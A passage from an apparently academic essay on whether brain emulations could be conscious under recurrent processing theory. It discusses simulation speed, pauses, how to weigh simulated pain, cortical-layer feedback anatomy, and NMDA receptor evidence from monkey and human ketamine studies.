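Let s be clock time, so that s = qt, and let R₁(s) be the activity of V1 at clock time s. Substituting gives:

qτ dR₁/ds = −R₁(s) + F(I(s/q) + w₁₄ R₄(s − q d₁₄))

The time constant and the delay are both q times longer, while the connection strength and F are unchanged. The equation for V4 changes in the same way, so the solution is the original one stretched in time by a factor of q. A loop that used to settle still settles, and one that used to oscillate 20 times a second now oscillates 20 times in 30 seconds. Tripling only the axon delays, however, could destabilise a loop because the neurons' response times would stay the same.

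On a real computer, the slowdown varies somewhat during a simulation. In Golosio and colleagues' simulations, it varied with the network's activity, so one simulated second might take 14 seconds to compute and another 17. But the program uses simulated time to decide when a signal takes effect, so feedback still arrives during the same activity as it would if the slowdown were constant.

### Could the loops need a particular speed?

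On the algorithmic reading, little more is needed to conclude that a slowed emulation would still have experience, because it performs the same operations in the same order and returns later results to the same earlier stages.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require more of the hardware but don't require a particular speed either. They argue that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, a computer with the same organisation would be conscious too. Its physical states would have to change as the brain's do, and respond in corresponding ways when someone interferes with them. However, their mathematics covers only systems that change in discrete steps and leaves out speed from the start, so it isn't independent evidence that speed is irrelevant.

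A spinning top falls over if it turns too slowly, because gravity doesn't slow down with it, although a top in a slow-motion film stays upright because everything in the film slows together. Anyone who thinks a slowed emulation would lose its experiences therefore needs to identify a process that matters to experience and keeps its ordinary pace. The brain's chemistry and its electrical fields are possible candidates. But an ordinary computer lacks both, so views that require them would rule out the emulation at any speed, because of its hardware.

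A chip that has a separate circuit for each neuron and runs 1,000 times faster than a brain is a harder case, because it could qualify on the causal-structure reading. A defender of a fixed time scale would have to say that signals travel around its loops too quickly for experience. Lamme suggests that conscious processing must extend over time, which gives this view some support, but he doesn't say how much time or whether he means clock time.

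Research on the experience of time might suggest a limit on how slowly an emulation could run and still have experience. In *Time consciousness*, Kent and Wittmann (2021) argue that a conscious moment lasts up to a few seconds. People hear "Hey Jude" as a single phrase, for example, although the first word has ended before the second begins. Kent and Wittmann criticize several leading theories, including recurrent processing theory, for covering only roughly the first 100 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. If a conscious moment could never last longer than three seconds of clock time, a feedback delay that takes 100 milliseconds in a brain would fill the whole moment in an emulation running 30 times slower.

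But these estimates come from people, in whom three seconds of clock time always goes with about the same amount of neural activity, so they can't show whether clock time or neural activity limits how long a moment lasts. In the slowed emulation, the activity that retains "Hey" would also last 30 times longer, so the two words could still be combined. Kent and Wittmann's complaint does mean that tests of an emulation should cover several simulated seconds, which would take about a minute and a half at the speed of the mouse model on Fugaku.

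Other animals provide some evidence against a narrow speed limit. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), notes that a flickering light looks steady to people at about 60 flashes a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see flicker at up to 146. Assassin flies process an image and prepare a response in 6 to 9 milliseconds, while human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 just to begin signalling. If these animals have experiences, experience is possible at speeds at least a few times greater than ours, though that is still far short of 1,000 times.

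Requiring a fixed speed for experience would also have odd consequences for a computer emulation. *FPGAFly* (2026) lists real-time factors from 0.054 to 5.8 for one model of a fruit fly's brain on 12 chips of the same type. If experience required a factor close to 1, an emulation whose speed varied that much could gain or lose its experiences without any change in what its neurons did in simulated time.

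### Steps, pauses and restarts

An emulation on a digital computer runs in discrete steps. Schöfmann and colleagues describe a cycle of four phases: each processor updates its own neurons and records which of them fire, collects the spikes, exchanges them with other processors, and adds each spike's effect to the receiving neuron's queue at the position set by the spike's delay. A cycle covers no more simulated time than the shortest delay in the network, so the processors always exchange a spike before it is due to affect another neuron. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a 100-millisecond feedback delay spans 1,000 steps. If the emulation runs 30 times slower than real time, each step takes 3 milliseconds of clock time.

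The physical signals in an emulation need not have the same timing as the biological ones. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe a simulator that sends some spikes across the supercomputer early and holds them until the simulated step when they are due. A spike on a slow axon might therefore cross the machine quickly and then wait in memory. This is compatible with the algorithmic reading, and with the causal-structure reading if a waiting spike counts as part of the loop. Kanai and Ma's approach suggests that it can count, because they accept clock-controlled memory registers as long as changing a register changes what happens next in the right way.

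Suppose an operator pauses the program for an hour after V1 has sent its signals forward and before the feedback returns. The numbers in memory don't change, so the next step gives the same result as it would have without the pause. Nothing in the emulation records the pause, so the emulation couldn't notice or remember it.

Recurrent processing theory implies that the emulation has no experience during that hour, because its neurons exchange no signals. Mogensen mentions the idea that the brain updates experience in jumps and holds each content until the next update, as a liquid-crystal screen does. That idea might suggest that the paused emulation experiences a single frozen image for the whole hour. This would make sense if a certain pattern of activity in memory were enough for experience, but Lamme ties experience to the exchange of signals.

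The state stored during the pause still causes what follows. A critic who says that the pause breaks the loop, so that the returning feedback no longer completes the same process, would need to explain why an hour is too long when the gaps between phases in every cycle are not. The critic could answer that any gap is too long, but that would rule out all emulations that update their neurons in steps. *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* contrasts integrated information theory, which treats consciousness as a series of discrete instances, with the workspace theory, which relies on sustained activity to make it continuous. Lamme's theory doesn't clearly require activity without gaps, and neurons in the brain also spend most of their time between spikes, although they don't all stop together.

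Saving the emulation to disk and restarting it a week later on the same kind of machine raises few new problems. Replaying a recording of its spikes is different because, as Kanai and Ma point out, a device that only plays back a stored sequence doesn't respond to a different input as the original would. If someone silenced V4, V1 would lose its feedback in the restarted emulation but would continue with the recorded response in the replay.

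### Receiving the world at ordinary speed

The stretched equation contains the input I(s/q), so the input has to slow down along with the emulation. A laboratory can do this by playing its films at one-thirtieth of normal speed, but it can't slow a live camera feed.

To an emulation running 30 times slower than a brain, a juggler's ball that spends one second in the air is in view for only 33 simulated milliseconds. If the emulation includes a realistic eye, its photoreceptors will barely have begun signalling when the ball lands. If the camera shifts as often as human eyes do, each view lasts less than 7 simulated milliseconds, which is too short for the feedforward sweep to pass even one level of the visual hierarchy. The emulation might still see the wall behind the juggler, because the wall doesn't move.

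A fast emulation has the opposite problem. If it ran 22.7 times as fast as a brain, a lamp that flickers 60 times a second would flash fewer than three times per simulated second, so the emulation could see separate flashes where people see steady light. A mask shown 50 milliseconds of clock time after a picture would arrive more than a simulated second later, long after recurrent processing had begun, and would probably fail to hide the picture. A live masking test could therefore give the wrong result even if every loop in the emulation worked perfectly.

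Matching the brain's speed on average isn't enough either. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes true real time, where the machine finishes every step on schedule, from mean real time, where only the total duration matches. If a machine falls behind and then catches up, a ball moving steadily in front of its camera will seem to speed up and slow down. A pause also becomes detectable, because the ball will appear to jump to a new position when the program resumes.

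An emulation that acts on the world is part of another feedback loop, which runs through its surroundings. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) note in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* that real-time speed matters for robotics and other systems that respond to the effects of their own actions, while faster speeds suit the study of learning over hours and days. If a slowed emulation turns a camera that still moves at normal speed, the new view arrives after far too little simulated time. This shortens one delay but not the others, so it can disturb the emulation in ways that uniform slowing can't.

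### How long is a simulated minute of pain?

Suppose an emulation of much more than visual cortex feels pain for one simulated minute. If it runs 30 times slower than a brain, that minute lasts half an hour on the clock. At the record speed for the small cortical circuit, it lasts less than three seconds. Mogensen disputes the natural view that, because the emulation goes through the same states, the pain is equally bad at both speeds. He argues that nobody has given a good reason to measure the badness of a pain by how long it feels.

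He imagines that people use a complete recording of the neural activity of a woman called Simone to build simulations of her life. They run one in under an hour and another over decades. Each simulation has all of her experiences, and none could tell from the inside how fast it was running. This seems to show that only felt duration matters.

Mogensen replies that comparing two experiences from the inside requires matching their moments. If we match them by the clock, the fast and slow lives differ at nearly every moment. Matching them by subjective time already assumes that subjective time is the right measure. If we instead accept any matching that pairs indistinguishable moments, then in a mind with almost no memory, a constant pain lasting two seconds would count as no worse than the same pain lasting one second. Each moment t of the shorter pain matches moment 2t of the longer one, and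 the subject could never tell the matched moments apart, but the longer pain is surely worse.

The example shows that two pains can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad. It is weaker evidence that slowing an emulation makes its pain worse, because a two-second pain in an ordinary brain would involve about twice as much neural activity as a one-second pain, whereas a slowed emulation goes through the same number of steps as it would at normal speed.

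Another argument for felt duration is that a computation has no built-in speed, so the same computation must produce the same welfare at any speed. Mogensen answers that experience happens in time, and a model that leaves time out is probably incomplete. That is a fair reason to doubt the argument, but it doesn't show that clock time is what's missing.

He also considers what felt duration might consist of. It might depend on how fast a person's thoughts run compared with outside events, but that relative speed doesn't seem to make a pain worse in itself. Or experience might come in brief frames with unconscious gaps between them, so that a faster frame rate fills more of each minute with pain. On that view too, how bad the pain is depends on how much clock time it fills. If each frame lasts 20 milliseconds and each gap 30, removing the gaps makes the pain at most two and a half times worse.

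This last possibility makes Mogensen's position hard to apply to computers. Schöfmann and colleagues say that processors in conventional machines spend most of a simulation waiting for data. If the pain exists only while the neurons exchange signals, adding idle time between steps lengthens the run without lengthening the pain, but slowing the exchange lengthens both. Two emulations with the same real-time factor could then contain different amounts of pain.

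Others give felt duration more weight. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* put the chance of morally relevant differences in subjective time between species at about 70 per cent. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whom Mogensen discusses, used the idea to argue that very fast digital minds might one day have most of the welfare in the world. A day of running a fast emulation can contain weeks of suffering if simulated time is the right measure, but if clock time is, the same painful episode is worse on a slow machine because it lasts longer. An operator who can't avoid a painful episode of fixed simulated length should run it quickly, since that shortens the pain by the clock and leaves its simulated length unchanged.

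## Must an emulation send feedback to the right cortical layers?

Recurrent processing theory probably doesn't require feedback to reach particular layers. In the cortex, feedback fibres mostly end in different layers from the fibres that bring in sensory signals. This separation seems to help the wider scene change how strongly a neuron responds without changing which features it responds to. An emulation that merged the layers could lose this effect, but its builders could restore it in other ways. Linton (2021), for example, gives the layers a bigger role in *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map*, arguing that what we see depends on the feedforward signal in one layer of V1, not on feedback.

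### Where the fibres end

Anatomists number the layers from the surface inwards. Layers 1 to 3 are superficial, and layers 5 and 6 are deep. Layer 4 has several subdivisions in monkey V1, and the lowest, 4C, receives most of the signals from the thalamus.

| Layer of monkey V1 | Main inputs | Main destinations of its output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feedback | Few cell bodies, so little output |
| 2 and 3 | Layer 4, horizontal connections, some feedback | Higher visual areas |
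| 4C | Thalamus | Other layers of V1 |
| 5 | Feedback, horizontal connections | Other layers, structures below the cortex |
| 6 | Feedback, some input from the thalamus | Thalamus, layer 4 |

In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen arranged the monkey's visual areas in a hierarchy based on the layers where the connections between them start and end. Feedforward fibres start mostly in the superficial layers and end mainly in layer 4 of the next area. Feedback fibres start mostly in the deep layers and end mostly outside layer 4. Anatomists can therefore tell which of two areas is higher from the layers their connections use. The rule doesn't measure how much higher, though, and a later analysis found 150,000 equally plausible orderings of the areas.

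Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, tried to supply the missing measure. They injected macaque cortex with dyes that travel backwards along axons, then counted the labelled cells in each area that projected to the injection site. If S cells lie in the superficial layers and I cells in the deep layers, the proportion in the superficial layers is:

SLN = S/(S + I)

Of the cells that project from V2 up to MT, 94 per cent were in the superficial layers. The proportion was almost zero for the long projection down to V4 from perirhinal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, but 43 per cent for feedback to V4 from TEO, a visual area just above V4. Feedback between neighbouring areas therefore comes from both superficial and deep layers. The superficial cells connect point to point in both directions, while the deep cells connect more diffusely. An emulation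 that drew all its feedback from deep layers might lose the precision needed to mark a small figure in V1.

An emulation could send feedback to the right layers but the wrong cells. In *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021) used viruses that cross a single synapse to trace inputs to macaque V1. V1 neurons that send signals to V2 received direct feedback from V2, but not from the other areas that project to V1. An emulation that connected V2 to randomly chosen neurons in the correct layers would have fewer of these direct loops.

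According to *Visual cortical areas of the mouse*, feedback avoids layer 4 in mice, as it does in monkeys, but mouse feedforward fibres end in the superficial and deep layers as well as in layer 4, so the two kinds of signal share several layers. Yet Kirchberger and colleagues showed that mice need late V1 activity to tell a figure from its background. Useful recurrent processing evidently doesn't depend on strict separation by layer, though mice may keep the signals apart in some other way, for example by sending them to different cell types or different parts of a cell.

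### Recording from every layer

To see which layers receive feedback during a task, experimenters lower a thin probe through the whole thickness of the cortex. van Kerkoerle, Self and Roelfsema (2017), in *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory on activity*, used probes with 24 contacts a tenth of a millimetre apart. Each contact picks up the spikes of nearby neurons and the slower changes in voltage around them. The voltages reveal where current enters the cells, which is usually where excitatory synapses are active. With φ(x) as the voltage at depth x, the estimate is:

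CSD(x) = −σ [φ(x − h) − 2φ(x) + φ(x + h)]/h²

Here h is the distance between the depths compared and σ is the conductivity of the tissue. A negative value, called a sink, means current is flowing into cells at that depth. Researchers can therefore compare the layers where input arrives with the layers where firing changes.

Self, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct Roles of the Cortical Layers of Area V1 in Figure-Ground Segregation*, recorded from all the layers of V1 while monkeys separated figures from their backgrounds. The first response came after 40 milliseconds in layers 4 and 6, which receive fibres from the thalamus. At about 70 milliseconds, the figure's boundaries produced synaptic currents and stronger firing in upper layer 4 and the superficial layers, as expected if horizontal connections detect boundaries. About 30 milliseconds later, input arrived in layers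 1, 2 and 5, where feedback fibres end, and neurons representing the whole figure began to fire more. This agrees with Poort and colleagues' model, in which feedback fills in a figure's interior.

The 2017 experiment used a different task, in which two monkeys saw several curves and had to work out which one was connected to the point they were looking at, then move their eyes to its far end. The researchers placed a piece of curve in the neurons' receptive fields and changed a distant segment to control whether that piece belonged to the relevant curve. The neurons' first response was the same either way, but they later fired more if the piece belonged to the relevant curve. The extra firing was strongest in the superficial and deep layers and weaker in layer 4, and the extra sinks were in the superficial layers and layer 5. All 37 probe insertions showed the effect on firing.

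In another version, the curves vanished after 150 milliseconds and the monkeys had to trace them from memory. Neurons representing the relevant curve's former location still fired more. The sinks had almost the same pattern and about the same size as when the curve was visible, but the change in firing was smaller. So roughly the same feedback has more effect on a neuron when a stimulus is already driving it. But feedback has some effect even without a stimulus, so the claim that it only amplifies existing responses is a little too strong.

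The task involves attention and memory, but it is relevant to Lamme's theory because it produces a pattern of sinks like the one for figures. Neither experiment blocked the feedback, and van Kerkoerle and colleagues acknowledge that only an intervention could prove that feedback causes the later changes.

### Context reaches layer 4 as well

Information about the wider scene also reaches layers beyond those where feedback ends. In *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*, Zhu, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied border ownership, in which a neuron responds differently to the same edge depending on which side the object is. They placed one edge of a large square in the receptive fields of V1 neurons and moved the rest of the square from one side of the edge to the other. Of 621 neurons, 133 responded differently. In layer 4C, 23 per cent did, about the same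 proportion as in the other layers.

They then compared the timing of spikes in pairs of neurons, one in layer 4 and one in the superficial or deep layers. For small striped patches, which mainly produce feedforward activity, the layer 4 neurons tended to fire before those in the superficial layers. For the large squares, the timing shifted towards earlier firing in the superficial and deep layers relative to layer 4. The larger this shift, the stronger the border signal tended to be, although the statistical model accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation. Signals about the square probably arrive outside layer 4 and then spread into it. In V4 too, border ownership appeared first in the deep layers, whereas small stimuli produced a different order (Franken and Reynolds, 2021, *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex*).

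The monkeys in the V1 experiment were anaesthetised. Zhu and colleagues think feedback probably produced most of the border signals, because horizontal fibres are too slow. If they are right and the monkeys were unconscious, feedback can reach the correct layers and carry information about objects without producing any experience. Lamme could answer that these signals are weaker or less extensive than those of an awake animal, and that anaesthesia abolishes the stronger firing inside a figure, but then the layers that feedback reaches can't explain why one animal is conscious and the other isn't.

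### Do feedforward and feedback signals have their own rhythms?

The activity of cortical neurons often rises and falls rhythmically. The 2017 study defines alpha as 5 to 15 cycles a second and gamma as 30 to 90. *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks*, a review, describes a 2014 experiment in which van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded from V1 and V4 while monkeys separated figures from backgrounds. Gamma spread from layer 4 to the superficial and deep layers and travelled in the feedforward direction. Alpha started in layers 1, 2 and 5 and travelled in the feedback direction. Each rhythm thus seemed to begin in the layers that receive fibres running in the same direction.

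Alpha isn't a reliable enough sign of feedback to use as a check on an emulation. The review also describes work that found different sources of alpha in different visual areas. *Stimulus dependence of directed information exchange between cortical layers in macaque V1* (Gieselmann and Thiele, 2022) reports that large stimuli, which should engage more feedback than small ones, produced strong gamma that began in layer 5, contrary to the usual account.

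More alpha doesn't mean more of the recurrent processing that Lamme has in mind, either. In the curve-tracing task, the relevant curve produced extra firing with more gamma and less alpha. A model can also produce a feedback rhythm because of the properties its neurons were given. *Distinct feedforward and feedback oscillatory processing in a full-scale spiking network model*, a thesis, describes simulated alpha that spread from V4 to V1 after the model was given neurons that resonate at about 10 cycles a second. Realistic rhythms would make an emulation more like the cortex, but they wouldn't show that its feedback helped to organise a scene.

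### Layers in the human brain

Researchers can use very strong magnetic resonance scanners to study cortical layers in healthy people, but the layers are thin. In macaques, layer 4C is about 0.28 millimetres thick. *The superficial layers of the primary visual cortex create a saliency map* (2025) used measurements 0.82 millimetres across, so one measurement could cover several layers. *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging* (2026) reports measurement volumes of about 0.04 cubic millimetres, roughly a third of a millimetre on each side, which is small enough to show layer 4 in V1.

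Illusions help isolate feedback because people report something that isn't in the picture. In the Kanizsa illusion, discs with missing wedges suggest a triangle whose sides aren't drawn. *The potential of laminar functional MRI in refining the understanding of epilepsy* describes a scanning study of this illusion by Peter Kok and colleagues. According to Linton, they found extra activity only in the deep layers of V1. Pizzuti, Gulban and colleagues (2025), in *In the brain of the beholder*, also studied feedback to V1, using dots that people can see moving in either of two directions while the display stays the same.

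Different kinds of feedback may end in different layers. In *Differential destinations, dynamics, and functions of high- and low-order features* (2026), 18 people compared objects shown away from the centre of their gaze. The part of V1 that represents the centre gave no strong response, but its activity still carried information about the objects' category. This information was distributed differently across the layers from information about orientation. An emulation with a single feedback connection to "the superficial and deep layers" would not reproduce this difference.

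Activity in the right layer doesn't prove that feedback caused it. In the saliency study, people saw bars tilted differently from the bars around them. The response to this contrast was strongest in the superficial layers of V1, as the researchers had predicted for horizontal connections but not for feedback. Lamme counts both as recurrence, but a laboratory that tuned an emulation's feedback to match such measurements could be tuning the wrong connections.

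### Changing the strength of a response but not its meaning

A V1 neuron might fire 20 spikes a second for vertical lines and 5 for horizontal ones. If being part of a figure raises its response by 30 per cent, the rates become 26 and 6.5. The neuron still fires four times as much for vertical lines, so other areas can still use its firing as a sign of them. If feedback instead added 6 spikes a second whatever the stimulus, the rates would be 26 and 11, and the neuron would fire 6 spikes a second even for a blank screen, so context would have begun to obscure the information its firing carries about the lines.

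The anatomy suggests why feedback might change the effect of a cell's other inputs more easily than it makes the cell fire by itself. Many deep pyramidal cells have a long branch that reaches up to layer 1, and feedback that arrives there is far from the cell body. The receptors at feedback synapses may contribute too. Feedback can also reduce responses. *A DCM study of spectral asymmetries in feedforward and feedback connections* notes that feedback ends heavily in layers 1 and 6, and that both layers appear to inhibit the pyramidal cells between them through local inhibitory neurons.

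Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2026), in *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses*, found a similar division in mice, whose layers separate the two pathways less strictly. They studied the connections between V1 and PM, a higher visual area. Feedforward activity was associated with stronger additive changes in the neurons' responses, while feedback activity was associated with stronger multiplicative changes and better decoding of the stimulus from those responses. Activity in either pathway could be associated with both excitation and inhibition, so the division wasn't absolute.

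A model with one undivided population per area treats both kinds of input alike. In the two-area model, V1's activity settles at:

r₁ = F(I + w₁₄ r₄)

If F is a straight line, feedback from V4 simply adds to V1's response. If remembering a picture activates V4, V1 then responds much as it would if part of the picture were in front of the emulation.

Builders can prevent this by giving feedback its own term:

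r₁ = F(I(1 + a r₄) + b r₄)

The number a sets how much feedback scales the response to the eyes' input, and b sets how much feedback can drive V1 by itself. The curve-tracing results suggest that b should be small but not zero. A negative a would let feedback suppress a response. The original model sometimes doesn't need the extra term, because an exponential F turns addition into multiplication: e^(I + c) = e^c × e^I. Layers are therefore one way to produce multiplicative feedback, but a population that isn't divided into layers can produce it too.

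Even with separate input terms, an undivided population has only one output. The superficial and deep layers of the cortex can send different signals to different places, so V4 could send one signal to higher areas and another to V1. In the undivided model, higher areas and V1 both receive r₄. Sending them different signals requires at least two populations for each area, and models with a separate population for every layer already exist. Such a model could also reproduce the sequence that Self and colleagues recorded, which a model without layers can't represent.

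### Are layers only a means?

Lamme's definition of recurrent processing doesn't mention layers, and the theory's advocates don't rule out consciousness in insects, which have no cortical layers. On the algorithmic reading, an emulation could therefore merge the layers if its feedback still had the right effects. Merging them is harder to justify on the causal-structure reading, because it removes parts that act on one another in the brain. But defenders of that reading would still need a reason to count those parts as essential to experience.

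Bergmann, Morgan and Muckli (2019), among others, have suggested that we experience feedback to layers 2 and 3 as perception and feedback to layers 5 and 6 as imagery. If so, an emulation that sent feedback to the wrong layers might imagine a triangle when it should see one. The curve-tracing experiment doesn't fit this proposal very well, since looking at a curve and tracing it from memory affected nearly the same layers. Linton adds that visual input also reaches layers 5 and 6, so they can't be reserved for imagery.

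Linton's own account starts from a distinction between seeing and judging. Two people looking at a page see the same marks even if only one can read. He thinks many supposed cases of seeing are really cases of judging. In one picture, three identical copies of a car appear at different distances along a road, and the furthest seems largest. Researchers have found that V1 activity follows this apparent size. But when Linton drew identical squares around the cars, the squares looked almost the same size. If the picture had stretched that part of the visual field, it should have stretched the squares too. He concludes that people see the cars as equal in size but misjudge them as different.

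V1 would then contain both what we see and our first judgements about it. Linton suggests that feedforward activity in layer 4 is the visual experience, and activity in the other layers is judgement. He also has some sympathy for an alternative in which experience occurs in layers 5 and 6, where perception and imagination compete, and hallucinations occur when imagination wins.

This contradicts Lamme, because masking leaves the feedforward response intact. Linton answers that failing to detect something doesn't mean failing to see it. A screen could get brighter in steps too small to notice, yet people would easily notice a jump from the first brightness to the fourth, so the small steps must have been changing their experience. He also accuses Lamme of inconsistency for saying that people see changes they fail to report but don't see figures hidden by a mask.

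The brightness argument shows that an undetectable difference can affect experience. It is much less convincing for masked figures, which people would notice at once without the mask. It removes one reason for calling the figures unseen, but gives no reason to think that people see them. Lamme also has a reason to treat the two cases differently, since a well-timed cue can let people detect a change they would otherwise miss.

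The anatomy causes more trouble for Linton. His best example of pure seeing is a random-dot stereogram, a pair of dot patterns that produces a shape in depth when each eye sees one of them. But he also reports the common view that V1 neurons only compare the two images locally and that depth perception depends on later areas. Layer 4C is an especially poor candidate for producing this perception, since most of its neurons in macaques respond to only one eye. The border ownership recordings also show that context affects layer 4. He says that mice lack the higher visual areas that recurrent processing requires, yet silencing such areas in mice weakens the figure signal in V1. And to keep feedback out of experience, he has to deny that we strictly see motion, illusory contours or surfaces, which is hard to accept.

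If Linton were right anyway, an emulation could see without feedback loops, and removing them would take away only its judgements about what it saw. Keeping the layers separate would matter more than it does for Lamme, because a single population of neurons would mix visual experience with those judgements. But Linton is less committed to layer 4 than to the idea that feedforward processing dominates somewhere in V1, so a separate population that received mainly feedforward input might be enough, even if it wasn't labelled as a layer.

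## Must an emulation include NMDA receptors and synaptic change?

An emulation of visual cortex probably needs feedback that acts slowly and most affects neurons that are already active, because this seems to be what NMDA receptors contribute to recurrent processing. A fairly simple equation can reproduce this effect without simulating the receptor's chemistry. Lamme also argues that recurrent processing matters because it leads to learning, but an emulation with fixed synapses could probably have experiences if a learning emulation could, since their activity while looking at a picture would be almost the same.

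### One chemical, two receptors

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex contain both AMPA and NMDA receptors, which glutamate activates. In one of the model neurons in NEST Simulator, a program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, the time constant (the time a current takes to decay to 37 per cent of its starting value) is 2 milliseconds for the AMPA current and 100 milliseconds for the NMDA current. *NMDA*, a short guide to modelling the receptor, gives decay times of 25 to 120 milliseconds.

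Suppose feedback returns to V1 every 17 milliseconds, as in the earlier example of a loop through another area. With NEST's values, 84 per cent of the NMDA current from one signal is still flowing when the next arrives, but almost none of the AMPA current is. Successive signals can therefore add up through NMDA receptors, and an error of a few milliseconds in the delay matters less than it would with AMPA receptors alone.

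NMDA receptors also depend on the voltage of the receiving neuron. The inside of a resting neuron is about 65 millivolts negative relative to the outside. At that voltage, magnesium ions block most of the NMDA channels, even when glutamate has bound to the receptors. If other inputs make the neuron less negative, the magnesium tends to leave and current can flow. Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens described the unblocked fraction with a formula that many simulations still use:

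B(V) = 1/(1 + ([Mg]/3.57) × e^(−0.062V))

Here V is the voltage in millivolts and [Mg] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell in millimolar, usually set at 1. At −65 millivolts the exponential is about 56, so B is 1/(1 + 56/3.57), or 0.06. The current also depends on how far the voltage is from 0 millivolts, where the current through both kinds of receptor reverses direction. Multiplying the open fraction by that distance gives the relative current through each kind:

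| Voltage of the receiving neuron | Unblocked NMDA fraction | Relative NMDA current | Relative AMPA current |
|---|---|---|---|
| −65 mV | 0.06 | 3.9 | 65 |
| −40 mV | 0.23 | 9.2 | 40 |
| −20 mV | 0.51 | 10.2 | 20 |

The two current columns assume equal numbers of receptors with glutamate bound. When the neuron's voltage rises from −65 to −40 millivolts, the same feedback signal delivers more than twice as much current through NMDA receptors but about 40 per cent less through AMPA receptors.

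This suits feedback that adjusts activity without starting it. If signals from the eyes have already excited a V1 neuron, feedback through NMDA receptors can make it fire noticeably more. If they haven't, the same feedback has only a small effect, through the few channels that are open even at rest. That would fit the curve-tracing experiment, in which feedback changed firing less when the monkeys were tracing a curve from memory.

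### Blocking each receptor in monkeys

Self, Roelfsema and colleagues (2012), in *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1*, tested this division of labour with drugs. They measured recurrent processing by figure-ground modulation. CNQX, which blocks AMPA receptors, greatly reduced the neurons' responses to visual stimuli but did not affect the modulation. Two drugs that block NMDA receptors reduced the modulation. APV also slightly reduced the visual response, while ifenprodil, which blocks only NMDA receptors containing the NR2B subunit, increased it.

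Ifenprodil shrank the figure signal even though the neurons responded more strongly to the picture. This is evidence that blocking NMDA receptors doesn't weaken the signal simply by making the cells less excitable.

The drugs didn't make the monkeys perform worse. Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2013) note in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception* that this was expected, because the drugs acted only on a small part of V1 and the figures were easy to see. The experiment connects NMDA receptors with the late signal in V1, but not with what the animal sees.

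A second monkey experiment suggests that the receptors' roles are less clearly divided. Herrero, Gieselmann and colleagues (2013), in *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1*, released the drugs within 0.02 to 0.04 millimetres of the recorded neurons. Here APV reduced firing almost as much as CNQX did. Attention to the stimulus still raised firing rates by about the same proportion when APV had blocked the NMDA receptors, although attention presumably acts on V1 through feedback too. But APV abolished two other normal effects of attention, which are to make each neuron's response more consistent from trial to trial and to make neighbouring neurons less likely to vary together.

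Herrero and colleagues suggest that the two experiments may have had different results because the teams injected the drugs in different places. Self and colleagues injected theirs at the border of layers 4 and 5, so changes in other layers might have resulted from changes there. Feedback about figures and feedback about attention might also use different connections.

Part of APV's large effect on firing could come from recurrent processing, because Herrero and colleagues measured responses between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, when V1 had already been receiving feedback for some time. The evidence that NMDA receptors carry feedforward signals is clearer in the visual part of the thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes to V1. Neurons there also respond less to visual stimuli when a drug blocks their NMDA receptors.

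Feedback probably uses plenty of AMPA receptors. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, built a model of 40 areas of macaque cortex to study Dehaene's workspace theory. The model behaved realistically only with more NMDA transmission in feedback pathways than in feedforward ones. Yet when they activated only a feedback pathway from the parietal cortex to V2, the peak AMPA current was more than five times the peak NMDA current. NMDA currents could still deliver more charge in total because they last much longer. With NEST's time constants, an NMDA current with a fifth of the AMPA current's peak would deliver ten times as much charge.

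An emulation that used only AMPA receptors at feedforward synapses and only NMDA receptors at feedback synapses would therefore be wrong about both. The evidence better supports a mixture at each synapse, with relatively more NMDA receptors at feedback synapses.

### Ketamine and memantine in people

Researchers can't inject these drugs into a healthy person's visual cortex, so the human experiments use drugs that reach the whole brain. Ketamine, an anaesthetic, blocks NMDA receptors at doses well below those that cause unconsciousness. Meuwese and colleagues, including Lamme, gave 16 people S-ketamine in one session and salt water in another. The dose was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, followed by 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per hour. In each trial, three diagonal lines appeared among many horizontal ones, and a mask followed after 66 to 467 milliseconds. Participants had to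 say whether the three lines formed a row or a column and identify a letter at the centre of the screen.

Ketamine made participants worse at judging the lines, which requires combining separate elements into a figure, and at identifying the letter. The effect sizes, calculated from the published statistics as partial eta squared (which runs from 0 to 1), were 0.53 for the lines and 0.48 for the letter. The loss was significantly larger for the lines, so ketamine may well have affected the grouping of features in particular, but it clearly did other things too. Participants also felt more sedated on the drug. Those who felt most sedated weren't reliably the worst at judging the lines, although 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate connection.

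van Loon and colleagues (2016), in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Distorts Object Recognition by Reducing Feedback to Early Visual Cortex*, looked at the brain more directly. They scanned people viewing Mooney images, which are photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white. Most people can't tell what such an image shows until they see the original photograph, and afterwards they recognise it easily. Once people had recognised an image, their brain activity in response to it became more like the activity that the photograph produced. Activity patterns for different Mooney images also became easier to tell apart. These changes occurred in early visual cortex and in a higher area that responds to objects. Ketamine distorted them only in early visual cortex.

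One would expect this if the higher area still recognised the object but its feedback had less effect on the areas below. But scanner signals are too slow to show the order of events, and ketamine also acts on other chemical systems in the brain.

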